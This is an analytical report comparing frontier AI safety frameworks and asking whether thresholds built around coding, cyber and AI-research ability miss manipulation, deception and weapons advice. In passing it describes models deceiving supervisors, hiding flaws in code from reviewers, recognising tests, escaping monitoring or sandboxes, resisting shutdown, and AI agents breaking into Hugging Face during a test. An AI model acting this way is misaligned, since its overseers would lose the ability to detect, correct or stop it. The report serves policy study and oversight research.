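# Whether coding-centred capability thresholds miss dangers that need no code

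## How a capability threshold works and how it can miss a danger

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it will do when a model poses them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI developer Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised to write their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more made the same promise later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

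A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards or a stronger argument that the model is safe. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first defined capability levels, set the protections each level required, and committed to pausing if it could not put them in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic loosened this link between capability levels and required protections in February 2026, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind still base their frameworks on it.

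METR found that most of the policies cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of the people who build AI. Developers judge the last two mainly by software, hacking or AI-research tasks, so those thresholds are coding-centred. The weapons thresholds rest on other tests and often also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (together with biological weapons, CBRN). But a model could also contribute to a catastrophe by a non-code route, meaning that its decisive contribution is something other than writing or running software. One such route is advising someone who wants to make a weapon. Another is harmful manipulation, which means systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that lead to large-scale harm. A model might also practise strategic deception, misleading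 the people it works for to reach a goal they did not give it, or direct people who then do the damage. Thresholds for these last three dangers are rarer. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list persuasion or manipulation.

### How much harm counts as severe

Frameworks cover the worst outcomes and leave lesser harms to other policies, but developers draw that line in different places. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy, sets the line much higher than its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) give no general figure for deaths or financial losses.

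| Document | Term | What the term covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | Includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or loss, from a single incident |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
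| Google DeepMind | Severe harm; significant harm | Two grades, with no figure for either |

The choice of bar can determine whether a danger is in scope. If an AI-run manipulation campaign set off a riot that killed 200 people, the harm would meet the bar in OpenAI's legal document but fall well short of the one in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning rather than adopting a statutory definition, but for novel chemical and biological weapons it specifies consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* was vaguer about how many people had to be harmed. It counted severe harm to or the death of "many individuals", and expressly included existential risk.

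### From threat model to safeguards

Setting a threshold begins with a threat model, a description of who might do what harm and with what help. OpenAI's threat model for biological and chemical weapons concerns non-state terrorists who have only a basic technical background and want to produce a known agent. The AI model supplies expertise they lack. In the passages METR reproduces, Meta breaks the same danger into scenarios. In one, small cells of people with low or moderate skill consistently manage to carry out complex laboratory protocols.

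The developer then works out what a model would need to be able to do for the story to come true, and sets that as the threshold. Google DeepMind's framework, now in version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, is a clear example. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs for such a path. Since April it has also set Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

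A model that lacks any one ability in the minimal set counts as below the level, which is sound only if nobody else can supply that ability. A model that plans an attack well but cannot act in the physical world may need just one willing helper. Google DeepMind largely avoids this problem for weapons because it defines that level by the help a human attacker receives.

Such help is usually called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 5 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 20 in 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the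 baseline in the past stops a developer from reasoning that its new model adds little because last year's was nearly as good.

Google DeepMind's weapons level requires uplift that produces additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it would add 200 expected deaths a year. The company doesn't define "severe" with a number, so two assessors could agree on that estimate and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

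Nobody can test a threat model directly, because that would mean letting someone build the weapon. Developers instead run evaluations, which are tests used to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. An evaluation usually measures a proxy, an ability that stands in for one the developer cannot measure. OpenAI tests whether a model can provide critical information at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. Some of the questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work, and a good written answer is a proxy for useful help in the laboratory. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the actual threshold. It can then follow up with slower work, such as having human experts probe the model or running laboratory studies. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and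 sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment.

OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a pass does not establish that it has. Much therefore depends on low scores, yet failing a proxy test rules out a danger only if every model capable of that danger would pass. A laboratory quiz plausibly meets that condition for coaching a novice, as does a hacking exercise for cyberattacks. A coding test would meet it for manipulation or recruiting accomplices only if models never became capable of these before they could pass the test. That is an empirical claim, which the definition of a threshold does not guarantee.

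At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The group may find the model over the threshold or under it, or call for more research. It may also find that the company cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold for that reason, without direct evidence that it was, which is called a precautionary designation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies doing much the same in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons. Further tests can later confirm such a suspicion. OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and after more testing it concluded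 in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model did.

All of this concerns what a model can do, which is different from its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie to its supervisors but rarely do so unless told to. The difference matters less in cases of misuse, since the user brings the bad intention. When the model itself might cause harm, developers look at both. Anthropic's recommended case against sabotage by AI systems can draw on tests showing that the systems cannot carry it out unnoticed, and on evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate.

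When a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it applies two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use or verifying users' identities. Security safeguards keep outsiders from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google DeepMind also requires a safety case, a reviewable argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI's framework was under revision. The levels were still in use that November, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only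 to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### When a model reaches no threshold

Under Google DeepMind's rule, a model that reaches neither a critical nor a tracked level "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for further development and deployment. The company reasons that such a model should lack the abilities it would need to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

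That reasoning holds as long as the levels cover every serious path, are set low enough, and have tests that detect the models that reach them. If any of these conditions fails, a model can go forward without anyone having to argue that it is safe, because the framework requires an assessment of residual risk only for models that have reached a level. Treating doubtful results cautiously doesn't make up for a missing threshold either, because a developer can make a precautionary designation only under a threshold it has already written.

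Google DeepMind also applies a wider set of safety practices to its models whatever their level, continues to look for new risk domains, and reviews the framework at least once a year. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. These measures reduce the harm from an omission, but they don't change the verdict, which the company reaches internally. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, considers the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

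Other developers have written the same default less bluntly. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed deployment under existing safeguards when a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. At OpenAI, if a model scores below the set marks on automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI has more recently added a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic's current policy departs furthest from the default. Every three to six months the company must publish a Risk Report that explains how it chose which dangers to assess and gives an overall judgement of risk, so a model is not judged safe merely because it has crossed no thresholds.

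### Three ways to miss a danger

The simplest failure is that no threshold covers the danger. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each condition keeps the list manageable but excludes some dangers. The measurability condition excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. The last condition excludes harm that builds up slowly and that society could in principle undo, which is how many people would describe the spread of false beliefs. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it decided that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and it has since handled it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

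In other cases a threshold exists, but its test or its consequence is weak. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its governance framework but calls its approach exploratory. It sets graded levels of ability for cyberattack but not for manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to work better than evaluation before it. Google DeepMind has a manipulation level, which it also labels exploratory. Even an established test is less reliable if the model recognises it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

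Weak consequences are harder to spot because the framework does name the danger. OpenAI lists "Research Categories", capabilities that it studies but does not track, and one of them is a model's ability and propensity to undermine its own safeguards, including by deception. OpenAI envisages requiring safeguards robust to such behaviour if the model already has High or Critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. On that wording, a model skilled at deception but below all of those thresholds would prompt more research but no restriction. Google DeepMind's consequences can weaken in a different way. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, the company may take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The threshold's fixed baseline excludes that comparison, but it can still affect the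 decision.

A developer may also have a sound test but not run it, because a general or coding score did not move. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model against its capability levels before first releasing it, but screens later versions first. After a round of post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training, staff consider the version's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its performance on general capability benchmarks. They repeat the full assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and the company believes those gains could materially undermine its grounds for judging the risk acceptable. Staff "may" run lightweight versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the levels, but they don't have to.

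This approach has a practical rationale, since developers revise models often and a serious weapons or manipulation study takes experts and time. The risk is in assuming that a dangerous ability will improve only if general scores do. For example, training on sales conversations could make a model much more persuasive without changing its mathematics and programming scores. Those scores would then give the developer no reason to test manipulation again. It is hard to judge from outside how often this would happen, because Google DeepMind does not name its benchmarks and the phrase "meaningful new capabilities" leaves its staff room to notice such a change by other means.

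The other two developers also filter models. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update when the gain in capability is unexpectedly significant, and OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model derived from one below the High level. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis at release only for a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, though its regular Risk Reports cover every publicly available model.

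Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to distrust any single general score. Abilities remain "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at easier ones, and improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Their examples of failure are harmless, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, so they show that abilities can be uneven but not that dangerous abilities are. A recent OpenAI proposal has the same problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company wants shared limits on superintelligent systems to be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity fails to capture gains from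 techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Such techniques could make a model better at planning a harmful campaign without changing its perplexity.

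## Which thresholds rest on coding, cyber and AI research

Thresholds centre on coding for two of the three dangers that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, three of Google DeepMind's five critical levels, and one of the four rows in Anthropic's table. These thresholds matter more than the counts suggest, because Google DeepMind reserves its highest security levels for AI research and Anthropic ties its firmest commitments to AI research. But all three companies also have a weapons threshold, and Anthropic has no threshold for hacking.

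The counts come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (effective 8 July 2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025). These documents go out of date quickly. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy and reworded its AI-research threshold twice.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three, and the company has promised to change it. It gave its reasons on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and the company had early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

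OpenAI does not seem to have published the promised new version of its framework by December 2026. It relied on the existing one when it placed Astra at the Critical level in September. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that in October OpenAI revised a separate document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In November OpenAI described newer processes, such as safety cases, but the April 2025 thresholds still appear to be in force.

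The delay matters most at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. If a model does reach it, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the document does not specify them itself. OpenAI has since described its requirements in separate announcements. In the weeks after the July break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run and let work on Astra continue only where that work met the strictest security requirements.

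### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI defines two levels of hacking ability. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

A model equipped with tools reaches Critical if it can, without human help, develop zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Such exploits attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. Broadly, High covers a large increase in the attacks that defenders already face, while Critical covers attacks without a ready precedent.

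Google DeepMind has a single cyber level, for a model that "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. The definition does not specify how the model must contribute, so a model could in principle reach this level by choosing the targets and writing the deceptive emails while human hackers supplied the code. OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to develop or carry out the attack itself.

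A common test of these abilities is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Each challenge has a known solution, and usually nobody is defending the system while the model works, so a score of 76% does not establish that a model could run an operation against a well-defended company. Given the trend, OpenAI nevertheless planned and evaluated as though each new model could reach High.

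The evidence on Astra was broader. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited internal evaluations that indicated significant advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding (writing and running software over many steps with little supervision). OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level. It thus treated a gain in programming as part of the evidence for a danger in hacking, which is reasonable because finding and exploiting a software flaw is largely programming work.

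OpenAI's cyber threshold also controls protection against dangers other than hacking. Of the company's three High levels, only the one for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm that no user intended, during large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking could get past its monitoring or its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model runs. The company might then be unable to track any of the other risks. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber one.

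Because the trigger is hacking ability, a model that talked its supervisors into giving it more access, without breaking any software, would not set off the requirement. OpenAI has suggested a way to narrow this gap. One of its Research Categories covers a model's ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction, including by social engineering (tricking people into granting access or giving away information). As that category matures, OpenAI may require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category, though it lists this only as a potential response.

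The four rows of Anthropic's table cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyber capabilities. Anthropic can still test for hacking and discuss it in its Risk Reports, which must cover at least the threats in the table. But no level of hacking skill triggers a particular measure by itself. It would count only if it made one of the listed threats worse, for example by helping a model sabotage the company's own systems.

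### AI-research thresholds

The three developers ask whether AI can do AI researchers' work and whether progress has sped up, but they set their thresholds at different levels.

| Threshold | AI does the researchers' work | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No separate criterion |
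| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research-scientist agent | A generational improvement takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | No separate criterion |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No separate criterion | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
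| Anthropic | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, meeting either criterion is enough. The cost conditions can determine whether models meet a criterion. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on its researchers and AI models could do all their work for $4 billion. The models would meet Anthropic's criterion but would be too expensive to meet Google DeepMind's.

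Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be about 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the inputs to research, for example by making researchers twice as productive, would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

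OpenAI's measure of speed is more demanding. Its example is an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to o3, completed in four weeks, implying that it would have taken about 20 weeks at the pace of 2024. If such an improvement took ten weeks, progress would be about twice as fast as in 2024. That might meet Anthropic's criterion but would not meet OpenAI's measure of speed, although OpenAI could still place the model at Critical for being a superhuman research scientist. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially".

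Anthropic narrowed its speed criterion in July 2026 to require a rise in the overall rate of AI progress. If a shortage of computing power would have halved that rate and AI tools restored it to normal, Anthropic would not consider the criterion met, even though the tools would be responsible for a large share of all progress. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If the overall rate stays constant, Anthropic sees a strong argument that the existing trend would continue.

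To judge whether a model has crossed these thresholds, Google DeepMind runs evaluations and may also use information about how far AI has accelerated the company's research, so a coding benchmark alone does not settle the question. For misuse, the company has to allow for outsiders who put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers did. It does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is better evidence for these thresholds than for misuse.

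Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Its first policy included a benchmark of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, partly because predefined tests might miss emerging risks. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage.

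The worry that developers judge danger by coding scores alone does not fully fit these methods. A model could write excellent software and still be below every AI-research threshold if it could not replace a company's researchers and had not changed the pace of progress. Developers using the speed criteria can also detect a danger late. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", and OpenAI calls its own speed criterion a lagging indicator.

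The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. At the High level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security, because it treats that level as a deadline for making significant progress on preparing for Critical. Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for models that can accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that can fully automate it, on a scale based on one from the research organisation RAND. It recommends only level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It expects that a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen model capable of automating AI research to reach far more dangerous capabilities quickly.

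Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and three of its commitments depend on that label. It must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits information that matters for judging overall risk. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument, it must reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, and delay as needed until it does.

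A model would not count as highly capable just because it could help a novice make a biological weapon or could mislead millions of people, so the promises to delay would not apply on those grounds. The weapons row would still call for protection against misuse in the first case, and Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit.

### What each developer covers

In the table below, a threshold is binding if the developer has set a level and promised a response to it, although the developer usually judges whether a model has reached that level. "Exploratory" is the developers' own word for levels they may change substantially. Research categories are dangers that OpenAI studies but does not track. Anthropic's thresholds are partly binding because it plans to take some measures whatever other companies do, but it also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot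 commit to following alone.

| Developer | Cyber | AI research | Weapons | Manipulation | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Binding | Binding | Binding for biological and chemical; research category for nuclear and radiological | Absent | Research category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Binding | Binding, within loss of control | Binding for biological and chemical; under study for nuclear and radiological | Exploratory, with no levels | Exploratory |
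| Google DeepMind | Binding | Binding | Binding | Exploratory | Binding, at the lower "tracked" level |
| Anthropic | Absent | Partly binding | Partly binding, for chemical and biological only | Absent | Partly binding |
| Meta, 2025 | Binding | Absent | Binding for chemical and biological | Absent | Absent |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Binding | Binding, within autonomy | Binding | Absent | Absent |
| Amazon, 2025 | Binding | Binding | Binding | Absent | Absent |
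| xAI, 2025 | Binding limit on harmful answers | Absent | Binding limit on harmful answers | Absent | Binding limit on dishonesty in a test |

The last four rows describe the frameworks those companies published in 2025, which they may have revised since. Unlike the others, xAI's framework mostly limits what a model does, such as how often it answers dangerous requests, and sets few limits on its capabilities.

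Weapons are the only danger for which every developer in the table has a binding or partly binding threshold. All except Anthropic have one for cyber, and no developer has a binding threshold for manipulation. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, saw a similar consensus emerging around CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. It described the last of these as novel, with assessment methods still evolving.

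OpenAI's two rows differ because the company wrote its governance framework to meet legal duties, whereas OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. A reader of the Preparedness Framework alone would conclude that OpenAI has no process for handling manipulation as a severe risk.

A framework that covers deception may still measure it partly through coding. OpenAI's governance framework places deception under loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Each of the three tiers for this risk combines skill at general work with skill at evading oversight. At the second tier, a model has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI's examples at this tier include completing whole software projects and hiding flaws in code so that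 expert reviewers miss them.

OpenAI describes the tiers as if skill at evading detection and skill at complex tasks rise together, so a model that reliably evaded detection but was mediocre at complex tasks would fit neither the first tier nor the second. OpenAI's reviewers could still judge it dangerous, since they weigh all the evidence, and the company calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

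### Why AI research carries so much weight

The main reason is that AI research could bring every other danger sooner. If AI systems can build better AI systems, those systems may also be better at designing weapons, persuading people and evading oversight. Each new generation would arrive faster, leaving less time to test it and prepare safeguards. Anthropic argues that automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its table, and more, develop very quickly. OpenAI warns that new risks could emerge faster than its current practices could identify and mitigate them.

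On this argument, the threshold has to come early because a company may not have time to build the security and monitoring it needs once AI research is accelerating. By contrast, it can often add protection against a particular misuse after noticing the first signs of it. Google DeepMind also treats AI research as a risk factor for several paths to severe harm: people misusing a model, the model itself being misaligned, and society as a whole losing its ability to manage AI.

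Anthropic gives two further reasons for evaluating AI research ahead of other fields. It expects the work to suit the current strengths of AI systems, so they may cross the threshold there first. It also considers AI research "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". The developer employs the researchers whose work the models might take over and keeps records of its own progress, so it can observe changes in both without waiting for harm outside the company.

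OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025 when it split up its earlier Model Autonomy category. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked danger because it saw a distinct, plausible and potentially irremediable risk of rapid acceleration and already had separate evaluations for this ability. It moved two other parts to its Research Categories because their threat models were not mature enough. One was long-range autonomy, which includes social engineering. The other was autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Both could involve deceiving or paying people as much as writing software.

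### The objection that developers measure what is easy

Critics can fairly ask whether these priorities reflect where the danger lies or which tests are available. Anthropic's threshold for automated research names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields in which sudden progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, the company evaluates models only for AI research. A model trained on data from physical experiments might halve the time it takes to develop a new kind of military drone without being any better at AI research. Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds would not cover that ability, and its tests of AI research would not detect it.

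Anthropic partly answered this concern in October 2024, when it added its AI-research threshold and suggested that such abilities might be an early warning that AI could soon automate research in other fields. This is plausible for fields such as energy and robotics, because full automation would probably reach AI research first. Researchers can test many ideas in AI quickly and entirely on computers, while new batteries and robots require slow physical trials. The argument is much weaker for manipulation or for advising a novice on a known weapon. Neither requires a model to do original research, so a model could become capable of either before AI can automate research.

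Similarly, the argument from acceleration gives good reason to expect other dangers soon after AI research is automated, but no reason to rule them out before then. The developers accept this for weapons, which is why they set separate thresholds for weapons. But most have set no threshold for manipulation, or only an exploratory one.

Ease of measurement has also proved a smaller advantage than it seemed. In February 2026, Anthropic confirmed that its assessments had become more subjective. In April, it clarified the threshold's definition, explaining whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. It changed the definition again in July, conceding that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

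If a company can base a major AI research threshold on expert judgement and imperfect indicators, difficulty of measurement is not a good enough reason to have no threshold for manipulation. A manipulation threshold does warrant less confidence, because a developer can observe its own researchers but cannot study the people mass manipulation would affect in the same way. But Google DeepMind has written one while calling the research behind it nascent, so a developer can set a level and test against it even when it is unsure of the measure.

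## Whether coding skill predicts the other dangers

The best defence of coding-centred thresholds is that a model's abilities tend to rise together. A new model that programs better usually also solves harder mathematics, knows more science and writes more fluently. If persuasion, deception and weapons advice follow the same pattern, a model that was dangerous in any of these ways would also be an excellent programmer. A developer could then infer the danger from coding tests it already trusts, without measuring manipulation well.

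A coding threshold can serve as a warning of other dangers only if coding skill correlates with the dangerous abilities themselves, not just with scores on ordinary tests. Models must also reach the threshold before the other dangers begin.

### Evidence for a general factor

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 15 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicted its rank on tests in other fields fairly well.

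Other researchers have looked for a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed "general intelligence" as the explanation. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to AI models and compared his result with an earlier one by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contain similar analyses.

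| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | A selection from 39 | About half |

In humans the figure is typically 40–60%, so the finding of a dominant factor in AI models is solid. But the share is smaller in the analyses that use more benchmarks. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, while Epoch AI's collection also includes computer use, video and games. The four analyses also differ in method and in the models they include, so the pattern only suggests that one factor explains less as the tests become more varied. This matters here because persuading a stranger is less like a mathematics exam than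 any of these tests.

The shares also give rough correlations between tests. If one factor explains the same share of variance in every test, and nothing else links the tests, the correlation between any two of them equals that share. Under these simplifying assumptions, the four analyses imply correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes a stronger claim for a single measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's logarithmic version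 of the measure, where lower is better. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities appear in both cybersecurity and mathematics. If abilities in two such different fields appeared as perplexity fell, abilities in other fields might too.

Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he concedes that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Even on his account, a developer can use a general score to anticipate new abilities but not to identify them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without that knowledge, a developer cannot tell at what score a particular danger begins.

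### Where the pattern weakens

Epoch AI warns that a wide spread of release dates inflates its correlations. Almost any test would rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, taller children know more words because they tend to be older and better read, but height is a poor guide to vocabulary within a single class. A developer assessing a new model needs to know how it differs from other recent models, so correlations within one generation are more relevant than those across many years.

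Krakauer calculated correlations between four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The average correlation was 0.90 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 0.73 among those from April to September 2024, and 0.43 among later ones. He links the decline to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and gain more on some tests than on others. The last group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend. The best models were also near full marks on several older tests by then, which left little variation in their scores to correlate. The decline is a reason not to assume that a correlation from 2023 still holds, but it is weak evidence that the underlying abilities have become less closely related.

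Developers' priorities offer better evidence of a second dimension. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a smaller pattern of borderline statistical significance. Models at one end were good at multi-step tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most were Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI nicknamed the pattern "Claudiness". Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same tilt across most generations of Claude, although the mathematics gap had narrowed to within a point for the latest two models it covered. For scale, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

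The direction of such a tilt affects how well a coding alarm works. If a company concentrates on programming, its models will tend to set off the alarm early relative to their other abilities. If it uses post-training mainly to make its models more persuasive, they may set off the alarm late.

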